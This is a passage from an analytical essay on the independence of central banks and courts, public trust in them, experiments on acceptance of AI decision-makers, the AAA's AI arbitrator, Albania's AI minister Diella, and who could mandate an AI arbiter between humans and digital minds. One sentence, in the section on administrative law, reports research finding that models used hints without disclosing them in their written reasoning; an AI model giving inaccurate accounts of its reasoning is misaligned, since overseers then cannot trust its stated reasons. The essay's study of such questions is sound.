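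Roberts wrote this opinion too, and based the Fed's exception on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. It then turned to a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, followed the same principle, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, warned that mere suspicion of political control would damage a bank's credit, which is recognisably the commitment argument that Kydland and Prescott made almost two centuries later.

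### The charge of inconsistency

Some dissenters in Cook's case raised a question similar to Sotomayor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) summarises their opinions. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that almost any stated reason could count as cause, and that if the court had to consider the Fed's constitutional status, it should apply the Slaughter rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the subject deserved more than a few paragraphs, especially since the government hadn't challenged the Fed's protection. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, complained that the majority was settling difficult questions before the lower courts had established the facts.

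Brookings found the history superficial and concluded that a majority had simply judged political control of monetary policy too dangerous. This seems right, because the early banks were mostly private lenders with nothing like the Fed's powers, while the policy argument for treating money differently is strong. But that argument would also protect some other agencies, such as those that regulate electricity prices, because investors in power stations rely on the government's promises too.

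The exception may also be narrower than it looks. In a footnote, Roberts accepted the Fed's existing regulatory powers but declined to say that Congress could add others that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Giving the Fed a task such as regulating hedge funds might therefore put the governors' protection at risk. Overburdening a central bank, which Issing warned against, could then carry a legal risk in the United States.

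### What "cause" leaves open

The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness justified removal, while Cook argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post did. The majority rejected both positions and required a "substantial" cause. Whether a cause is substantial depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

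The majority didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong or whether the accusation, if true, would justify removing her. It also left unclear how far judges must accept the findings of a president's own inquiry. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* raised the possibility that a president could find a flimsy reason, hold a hearing run by loyalists and get the same result with better documentation. Brookings was more optimistic, because the majority had shown that it wouldn't simply accept a president's stated reasons. It also noted a Reuters report that other documents for Cook's Atlanta mortgage described the property as a vacation home.

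Trump soon tried again. The White House told Cook in August that he was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry", a term Roberts had quoted from an account of President Taft's investigation of two customs officials. According to the Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), the hearing would be closed to the public and last at most four hours, Cook could submit written statements before and after it, and the committee would recommend whether there was cause to remove her.

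Trump had chosen all three members for their government posts. According to Cook's lawyers, one of them, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said that there was cause. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that on 17 November Cook declined to appear and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The White House had warned that it might proceed without her and count her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the new date as 14 December. Both sides have asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

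A hearing gives an official little protection if the person conducting it wants to fill the official's seat. In Britain, the Bank of England's own board has to start the removal, and in the euro area judges decide. In the United States, the president chooses the investigators, receives their recommendation, makes the decision and nominates the successor. Only the courts, and the Senate when it votes on that successor, can check the president.

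### What interference costs

Turkey's president can dismiss central bankers without anyone else's agreement. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained direct control over the appointment of central bank governors in 2018. In July 2019 he dismissed a governor who had resisted cutting rates, and in November 2020 he dismissed another. He dismissed the next governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate from 17% to 19%. When markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15% against the dollar.

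Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by December 2021, although inflation was rising. The lira lost more than 40% of its value that year, and official inflation peaked at about 85% in October 2022. Inflation had already reached 36% before the war in Ukraine raised energy prices everywhere. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let new governors raise the rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year. The case is clearer evidence of the harm done by very bad monetary policy than of the harm done by dismissing a governor, but the policy would probably have been different without the dismissals.

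American markets hardly reacted when Trump announced that he had fired Cook. Investors may have expected the courts to stop him, or thought that one governor out of seven made little difference.

Politicians can also influence a central bank without removing anybody. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Thomas Drechsel, 2024) uses archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160, while Bill Clinton had six. Most contacts are innocent, so Drechsel had to separate pressure from ordinary conversation. To identify the effects of pressure in the economic data, he used the well-documented episode before the 1972 election, when Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises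 the price level by about 8%, with no lasting gain in output.

That is roughly what the inflation-bias model predicts. But the estimate depends heavily on one episode, and the early 1970s also brought price controls and the end of the dollar's link to gold. Nixon pressured Burns despite his legal protection, though he never tried to dismiss him. A chairman who knew the president could replace him at any time would presumably have found the pressure even harder to resist.

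Governments have sometimes captured constitutional courts by changing who sits on them. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone. It gave itself control over the nomination of constitutional judges, who had needed support from other parties. That October, the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. Within weeks, parliament removed most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws in response, and passed the tax again. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. By 2013 Orbán's party had chosen a majority of them.

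Both of Poland's main political camps helped weaken its constitutional court. In October 2015 an outgoing parliament elected five constitutional judges, two of them to seats that wouldn't be vacant until after its term. The new majority, led by the Law and Justice party, refused to accept any of the five and elected its own. The existing judges ruled that three of the original elections had been valid, but the president never swore those three in. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that a panel including one of the replacements wasn't a tribunal established by law. Law and Justice had packed the court to secure its own policies, but after the party lost power in 2023, the new government stopped publishing the court's rulings and treated many of them as having no force.

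Until December 2024, an ordinary majority in parliament could have enlarged Germany's Federal Constitutional Court or changed its judges' terms. Parliament then put the number of judges, the single twelve-year term and the ban on re-election into the constitution, with the events in Hungary and Poland in mind.

### Changing the rules and punishing the decision

A chancellor who raised the inflation target to 3% would take power back from the Bank of England without dismissing anyone. The public would know the new target and could plan for it, and the bank's committee could pursue it as independently as before. Australia's parliament did something similar when it changed the formula for sharing tax revenue. Changes like these support a body's legitimacy because they show that elected politicians still set its goal. But they must be rare, because a target that changed with every budget would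 not bind anyone.

Even abolishing an institution can be legitimate. Jackson fought the 1832 election partly over the Second Bank of the United States and won. Roberts blames that victory for many of the financial panics that followed, but an elected government is entitled to make serious mistakes.

Removing officials because of how they vote does more to defeat the purpose of delegating than changing their mandate does, although it is milder on paper. The mandate stays the same, but people can no longer believe that the body will follow it, and one dismissal may be enough to influence everyone who remains. Packing a court has the same effect. Removal for real misconduct has to be possible, because a bribed governor or judge has no claim to stay. Such removal is compatible with independence if someone who doesn't benefit from the vacancy decides whether the misconduct happened.

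Hungary is a harder case, because parliament changed the constitutional court's powers openly and with the required majority. A central bank can remain independent after a legislature rewrites its goal, but a constitutional court exists largely to restrain the legislature. If the majority that loses a case can immediately narrow the court's powers, the restraint has failed even though every vote was lawful. A stricter voting rule does not help against a party that already has two thirds of the seats. Canada's five-year limit offers some protection, because an override lapses unless legislators vote for it again after an election.

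## What public acceptance of independent bodies and AI deciders depends on

Politicians who want to take power back from an independent body have to consider how voters would react. In May 1974 Helmut Schmidt, about to become West German chancellor, warned his party's leaders that they could gain nothing from a public fight with the Bundesbank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side". Ehrmann's research review, *Trust in central banks*, recounts this warning and cites statistical evidence that national politicians are more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when the public trusts it less, especially if their own economy is growing slowly.

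Public acceptance helps protect independence, but it can't show that a body deserves its power. Surveys and experiments measure only whether people believe it does, a belief researchers usually call perceived legitimacy. People might believe it because they approve of the body's mandate, think its procedure is fair, like its results, or simply grew up with it.

### Trust in central banks

Few people can judge a central bank by its mandate, because few know what the mandate is. In a study published in 2015, Carin van der Cruijsen, David-Jan Jansen and Jakob de Haan gave Dutch households eleven statements about the ECB's objectives, and the average respondent judged fewer than half correctly. The ECB adopted its 2% target in 2021, and its consumer survey that September found that few households had heard about it, though those who had were more likely to know the objective. After the pandemic,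 when inflation was far above the target, most respondents in another Dutch survey thought keeping prices stable was the government's job.

Public trust in a central bank depends on results, including some that the bank is not responsible for. In the ECB's first decade, the share of Europeans who tended to trust it exceeded the share who tended not to by about 20 to 30 percentage points. After the financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis, the difference fell to about −20 points, and by late 2023 it had not returned to its earlier level. Ehrmann reports that trust rises with economic growth and falls with unemployment, neither of which is the ECB's primary objective. People also respond to conditions in their own country, although the ECB sets one interest rate for the whole euro area.

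One study of the years from 1999 to 2010 found that how far inflation was from the target had no effect on trust, after accounting for other economic conditions. But inflation stayed fairly close to the target in those years, so the study could hardly have detected a strong reaction. Later work suggests that inflation starts to reduce trust only when it is high enough to worry people. In Britain, net satisfaction with the Bank of England fell from between 40 and 50 in the early 2000s to −20 in the third quarter of 2023.

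The main European survey recorded no comparable fall for the ECB after the pandemic, though other surveys did. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. British respondents rate how well the Bank is setting interest rates "in order to control inflation", while Europeans say whether they tend to trust the ECB. A person can be dissatisfied with how a central bank sets interest rates and still tend to trust it.

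A central bank can also gain trust by going beyond its remit. Ehrmann cites research in which telling consumers about the ECB's work on climate change raised their trust in it. In the German household survey behind that research, 69% said the ECB's climate actions had increased their trust, mostly by a little. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2023 that taking on such goals without a clear legal mandate would weaken the case for independence. Powell and the households could both be right, because he was talking about what justifies a central bank's power and they were saying whether they liked what it did.

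Explaining the reasons for a policy seems to help. In an experiment by Ehrmann and two colleagues, telling consumers the ECB's inflation target made them more confident that the bank would keep prices stable, but the effect soon vanished and didn't reach people with little financial knowledge. When the researchers also explained the reasons for the target, the effect was larger, lasted longer and reached that group too.

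### Lasting support for courts

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished "specific support", which is approval of what an institution is currently doing, from "diffuse support", which is willingness to keep the institution intact even when its decisions are unwelcome. Researchers measure diffuse support for the US Supreme Court by asking people, for example, whether it would be better to do away with the Court if it made many decisions that most people disagreed with.

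For a long time, unwelcome rulings seemed to do little damage to public support for the US Supreme Court as an institution. In December 2000 the Court stopped the recount of Florida's votes, which made George W. Bush president. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence surveyed Americans soon afterwards and found little sign that the Court had lost legitimacy. Gibson's *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (2025) sets out a theory that would explain this. According to this theory, people learn allegiance to courts when they are young, and judicial symbols reinforce it. A ruling may disturb that allegiance, but people's commitment to democratic values restores it as the ruling fades from memory.

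A harder test of the theory came on 24 June 2022, when the Court's *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised almost half a century earlier. Matthew Levendusky and colleagues had been following about 1,200 eligible voters in each of three swing states since 2020, and also had 18 national surveys going back to 2005. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in Robes* describes the partisan division they found after *Dobbs* as an anomaly in that record. Democrats and Republicans now differed sharply over whether the Court was legitimate and whether to reform it, as well as over whether they liked it.

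Levendusky's team also found that knowledge of the Court and support for democratic values no longer protected it. Gibson is more hopeful. A 2023 national survey showed that the legitimacy lost after *Dobbs* had not returned, but he thinks support may be rebuilding because it is still closely tied to democratic values. That evidence is indirect, because a survey from one year can show this tie but not a rise in support. Davis and Hitt (2026) find that party loyalty and approval of the Court's recent work now predict whether Americans consider it legitimate, which fits Levendusky's account better.

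The older pattern may survive where a court has a less partisan reputation. *Dobbs* left abortion law to the states, and *Devolving Dobbs* (2025) found that the issue changed people's approval of their state's highest court without changing their diffuse support for it. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people tolerate losing a case if they expect to win others. Before 2022 the Supreme Court had disappointed each party in turn, for instance by upholding Obama's health care law in 2012 and weakening the Voting Rights Act in 2013. A body that always disappoints the same people probably can't keep their goodwill for long, even if each ruling is defensible.

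### Human approval of an AI's decision

Researchers can't yet study lasting support for an AI arbiter, so they describe hypothetical ones and ask people for their reactions. In an early experiment in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians made the decision, in another an AI did, and in a third the AI made suggestions and politicians decided. Every version came with the same pie chart showing how the money was divided.

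The table shows how much lower people rated the versions involving AI than the one with politicians alone, on a five-point scale.

| What people judged | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
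| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

Approval by politicians therefore removed most of the objection to the AI. People still felt that citizens had less of a say, although they rated their influence over the existing process at only 1.9 out of 5. The participants were volunteers with an interest in surveys. The only description they got of the AI's goal was a phrase about using all available data to get the best results, so they were judging an AI with almost no mandate.

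Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, used a similar design to study where to build wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in summer 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. Either an AI or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a regional authority had to approve them either way. Participants again thought they had less of a say with the AI, by 0.23 points out of 5, but saw no clear difference in fairness or the likely results. That small gap may have little to do with AI, because a citizens' council gives people far more influence than planning procedures normally do.

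The researchers also tried to raise the stakes by having half of the participants read a statement by Germany's economy minister that described energy as a weapon. This made no detectable difference to how they judged either process. But Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine only a few months earlier, and participants who didn't see the statement also tended to regard energy as a security matter, so the statement may not have made the stakes feel any higher.

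Studies of medicine also suggest that people want human approval of AI decisions. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, found that who bears responsibility mattered most when people chose between AI systems (31.5% of the total weight), followed by how explainable the system was (27.7%). They preferred doctors to remain responsible. Organ transplantation is closer to the problem of dividing scarce resources, but the evidence is thinner. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society, cites British studies in which transplant recipients were open to AI but wary of letting it handle high-stakes tasks unsupervised.

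### Appeals, explanations and the people who lose

Jobs are scarce, and employers already use AI to reject applicants for them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

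| Change to the system | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| System wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | +15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
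| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

People valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. They also acknowledge other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many errors, or may assume that a system with an appeal makes fewer errors than stated.

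The results also show that people may readily accept a poorly designed process. In the second row of the table, the AI rejects some applicants before any human sees them, so no human can correct mistakes in those cases. People still liked this almost as much as having a human decide every case. They cared least about the bias audit, the only feature on the list that checks for unfairness across many cases. An organisation that wanted to win acceptance with the least effort could add a human at the end of the process and leave out the audit.

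In a study of welfare benefits, telling some British participants that claimants could seek redress for an unfair rejection had no visible effect on their willingness to use AI, even though they believed it. The study, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI should handle claims. An earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), gives detailed results for 2,449 of them, surveyed in 2022.

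The two studies' results may differ because of how people saw the information. Job seekers compared two systems side by side, with the appeal on its own line, while the British participants never saw a system with an appeal next to one without. A side-by-side comparison probably exaggerates how much people would notice an appeal in ordinary life, but somebody who has just lost a benefit would pay much more attention to it than a survey participant does.

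Dong and colleagues also found that Americans would accept, on average, a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week the AI saved, and the British would accept 5 points. Current benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

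These gaps are modest, but they make it harder to justify an AI arbiter by its popularity. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so a majority could approve of a system that the people it rules on would reject. If digital minds have preferences of their own, humans may be even worse at guessing what those minds would accept, and no survey of humans can settle it.

### Warnings that the decision is irreversible

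*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people care about revocation. The study showed 1,201 people in Britain three short texts each, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work, and others described an AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest described the AI's benefits but also warned that the state would lose its own expertise and become dependent on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

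The benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also raised the average sense of lost control over government from 4.14 to about 4.5. With the warning about dependence, the sense of lost control reached 5.43, and trust fell below its level under human officials. The share of people answering on the "losing control" side of the scale rose from 45% with human officials to 82%. Depending on the warning, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

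These are large effects for a few sentences of text. But the warnings about appeals and secrecy had almost the same effect as the warning about dependence, which suggests that people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't include a version in which the government kept trained staff and could switch the system off, so their experiment shows that people dislike hearing that a decision is irreversible, but doesn't show whether a credible way of reversing it would reassure them. The experiment also didn't describe a human body that was equally hard to overrule. Many Europeans might also be alarmed to learn that changing the ECB's mandate requires the consent of every member state.

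These experiments provide the least evidence on whether acceptance depends on a mandate from elected politicians. None of them compared an AI given its goal by a parliament with one given its goal by a company or by officials. Starke and Lünich's participants were happier when politicians approved the AI's budget, but approving a budget is different from setting the AI's goal beforehand.

### Losing on paper and losing in earnest

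No participant in these studies lost a job, a benefit or a share of a budget, and most never learned whether the decision would go for or against them. That matters because people judge a process partly by what they get from it. *For Me or Against Me?*, a series of experiments on decisions by AI and humans, found that whether a decision favoured the participant affected how fair the AI seemed compared with a human. The second experiment, with 421 American participants, still used an imagined scenario.

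In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside the predicted support for each policy. Participants who used the display considered the process more legitimate. However, the AI only helped people understand each other and did not make any decisions. Participants also only disagreed with the outcome, which is much easier to accept than losing money.

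*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which Engel and colleagues had participants earn real money through a tedious task and pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations from a list of ten. Participants could give up some of their income to have a say in who received the money, instead of leaving it to chance. The more influence they could get, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them expected, correctly, that other participants would favour organisations they also found acceptable. Engel therefore concludes that they wanted influence mainly as a way to get the result they preferred, rather than for its own sake.

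This points in the opposite direction from the study of job seekers, in which people seemed to value procedure for its own sake. Both findings could be true, because a person may want both respect and money. But people showed more interest in results in the study with real money, which is some reason to suspect that they overstate their attachment to procedure when no money is at stake.

Hypothetical choices are still informative. In 2015 Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss towns on whether to grant immigrants citizenship, and found that largely the same immigrant characteristics influenced people in both. The Swiss voters, however, were deciding about other people. A survey participant who dislikes a ruling can only give it a low score, while real losers can strike, sue, vote for a party that promises to abolish the arbiter, or ignore the award,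 as India did. Whether they do so depends on how much they have lost, who else is angry and how much resisting could hurt them, none of which a short scenario captures.

Scenarios also can't show how familiarity would change people's views. Most Americans have lived with the Supreme Court all their lives, whereas participants in these experiments had a few minutes to get used to an AI that divides budgets. Their objections might fade with experience, as fears about new technology often do, or grow after the first serious mistake. The ECB's history gives some support to both possibilities. Its net trust was at least 20 points soon after it opened, when it had almost no record of its own, though it had taken over from national central banks that people already knew. It lost all of that net trust within a few years of a crisis, and trust recovered much more slowly than it had fallen.

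## Who would give an AI arbiter its mandate, and how narrow its remit could be

The AI systems in those experiments had almost no mandate, so participants had little chance to say whether it mattered who wrote one. Two real cases are more informative. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI that drafts rulings when both parties ask for it. Albania's prime minister announced an AI that would take over public contracts, but left most of the terms to be decided later.

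### Construction awards drafted by AI

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened their AI arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents without a hearing, and both sides have to opt in. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitration institution uses to generate awards. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and human arbitrators helped calibrate it.

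The AI first summarises each side's submissions. Both sides check the summary, so a builder can point out a misread invoice before the AI assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and the draft, makes any necessary changes, and signs the award, according to the AAA's announcement of a prize for the tool.

The mandate here is very clear, and the remit is a single case. The parties submit a particular dispute, and their contract and the law supply the standard for deciding it. If the human arbitrators rewrite many of the system's drafts, it is only doing a clerk's work. It becomes an AI arbiter, meaning one whose rulings people normally follow, when they sign nearly all of its drafts unchanged. The system is then making the decisions, although the person who signs remains legally responsible.

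In 2026 the association still limited the tool to the same kind of case but expected to expand it later in the year. It can do so without asking a legislature, because each new user consents separately. The 1,500 past awards show what experienced arbitrators think a delayed roof or a defective wall is worth. Nobody has a comparable record of fair divisions between humans and digital minds, so the arrangement would be hard to copy for allocating resources between them.

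### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as the cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports the promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

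There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. Five months after the announcement, an IT expert quoted in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) had seen no sign that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama has also described a smaller role than the original one. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, he said the competent commission would continue to make the final decision, using information from Diella.

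The system for tenders was still a plan in 2026. Rama told a press conference that experts had written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank had raised no objection and that building could start. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, help draft the technical requirements and evaluate the bids, according to the Albanian Government's transcript. Anyone with a complaint would be able to have the whole process reviewed by hand.

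Diella's legal basis is thin. The president's decree of 15 September 2025 appointed a cabinet without Diella and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Three days after the decree, the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025), after a 25-minute session and with the opposition boycotting the vote. This fell far short of the wide public debate that Tucker wants before a society delegates anything.

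Albania does have a relevant statute. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) explains that amendments passed in 2024 let officials use AI to help draft requests for bids, run auctions, process complaints and monitor contracts. This gives AI a remit but not a mandate, because the amendments don't specify what problem it should solve, how anyone will monitor it or who is liable when it fails. Brojka also understood that the government would buy a different system for procurement, so Diella may end up as little more than that system's public face.

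Prosecutors then investigated the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI). In December 2025 a court imposed restrictions on eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that investigators had obtained orders to seize more than €40 million in assets, that nobody had yet been indicted, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The government has since divided the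 agency's work between AKSHI and a new state-owned company.

The allegations weaken Rama's main argument, that nobody can bribe an algorithm, although they don't concern the software itself. Somebody chooses the supplier, the data and the scoring rules, and a bribe to that person could affect every later tender. Brojka similarly argues that an AI trained on past tenders with hidden corruption will favour the same bidders again and make the result look objective.

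On 17 November 2026 Rama's government presented a new model of centralised purchasing in which Diella is to help businesses (Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). Reports disagree about when AI will start work on procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (October 2026) reports that the economy minister promised it within the autumn, while *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's information agency, MIA, says she is aiming for autumn 2027.

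### Conditions from administrative law

Albania's legislators could have borrowed better terms from American administrative law, which has dealt for a century with the problem of giving power to agencies that know more than the legislature and may drift from their purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies that law to AI systems that help regulate other AI systems. Most of the paper's conditions for delegation would also suit an AI arbiter.

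Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo infers that society might keep some matters away from AI, or at least under close human direction, such as the military use of autonomous AI and the thresholds for critical risks. An agency must also give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of later. Judges can check both this and whether the agency considered all the evidence, even if they can't tell whether it reached the right answer. The people affected should hear about a proposed rule in time to comment, and the agency should have to respond.

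Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to inspect an AI's reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can inspect an official's. Perhaps they will, but a model's own account of its reasoning isn't safe to rely on. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An AI arbiter's published reasons would have the same weakness unless somebody could check them against what happens inside the system.

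The first condition is also weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only one year, 1935, and has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". If Congress told an AI arbiter to divide computing power in the public interest, the instruction would probably pass the American test, but the arbiter would still have to decide almost everything itself.

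Two of Caputo's examples concern allocation directly. In the first, a company might let an AI decide where to send its limited supply of safety testers, if the AI explained its choices and a human approved any very large shift. That looks reasonable, since everyone involved wants to find the same dangers. The second is computing power, which AI companies already ration among their users through prices and through software that routes each question to a model. If access becomes essential to ordinary life, Caputo suggests, users, who are all human in this example, may need enforceable rights to it, as people have with public benefits.

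### A constitution written by the public

Caputo starts with a principal that already has the authority to delegate. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri is more concerned with who that principal should be. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them judge their own answers against a written list of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects that Anthropic, a private company, wrote the list and so asks the public to trust Anthropic with political choices.

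Abiri's remedy is for citizens to write the document through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every frontier model operating in the country, whether run by a government or a company, would then have to be trained on that document. Abiri calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power and that training on written principles works as its developers claim.

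The proposal would give an AI arbiter much better authorisation than Diella has, but it would add little precision. A text that has to govern every model in a country, from homework helpers to hospital systems, can't include much detail about any one of them, and Abiri concedes that clear general principles may still leave a particular decision impossible to explain. Two arbiters could interpret the text as differently as South African and Colombian judges interpret the right to health care.

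A deeper difficulty arises when some claimants are digital minds. Abiri thinks AI lacks legitimacy partly because it stands outside any political community, and wants to root it in one by having that community's members write its principles. But whether digital minds are members would be part of the dispute. The political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that a democracy can't settle its own membership by voting, since somebody must first decide who gets a vote. History has mostly settled who belongs to existing countries, often unfairly, but nothing has settled whether digital minds belong.

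### Is the Model Spec an inflation target or a bill of rights?

AI companies write the nearest thing their models have to a mandate. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover.

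An inflation target is useful because anybody can compare 3.2% inflation with a 2% target. Care and human agency can't be checked against a number like this, so the Spec's wording is much closer to a bill of rights. It lists a few broad goods, and whoever applies them has to work out what they require in each case. The October revision moved it further in that direction, from something like a rulebook for an agent towards guidance for a trustee.

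Unlike a bill of rights, the broadly worded rules OpenAI sets for its assistant can be rewritten whenever the company chooses. A British chancellor can change the inflation target almost as easily, but the chancellor answers to Parliament and the target is a single number, so everyone can see what has changed. Broad wording and easy revision may be sensible for an assistant that a company is still learning to build, but they are a bad combination for an arbiter, because the losing side could never be sure whether the arbiter had interpreted the same rules differently or its owner had changed them.

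An AI that follows OpenAI's Spec is committed first to human intent, so it couldn't be neutral in a dispute between humans and anyone else. It would be unfair to fault the Spec for this, because OpenAI didn't write it for arbiters. An arbiter for such a dispute would need a different first commitment, and it isn't obvious who is entitled to choose it.

### The missing principal

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early account of why such a dispute might arise. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they argue that some future digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human has. Such minds might need very little to live on, think much faster than people, and get far more well-being from the same resources. They could also multiply as quickly as computers can copy files. An arbiter told to maximise total welfare might then give them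 nearly all resources.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the two sides may conflict less than this implies. Suppose digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger that 0.01% of it would exceed all the wealth people have now. The bargain is attractive only if that growth happens, and somebody would have to agree to it on each side's behalf.

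No existing authority could give an AI arbiter a mandate on behalf of both humans and digital minds, because legislatures represent only humans. If a parliament told the arbiter how to divide resources between them, one party to the dispute would have written the instructions. Similarly, India would not have accepted an arbitrator whose terms Pakistan had drafted alone.

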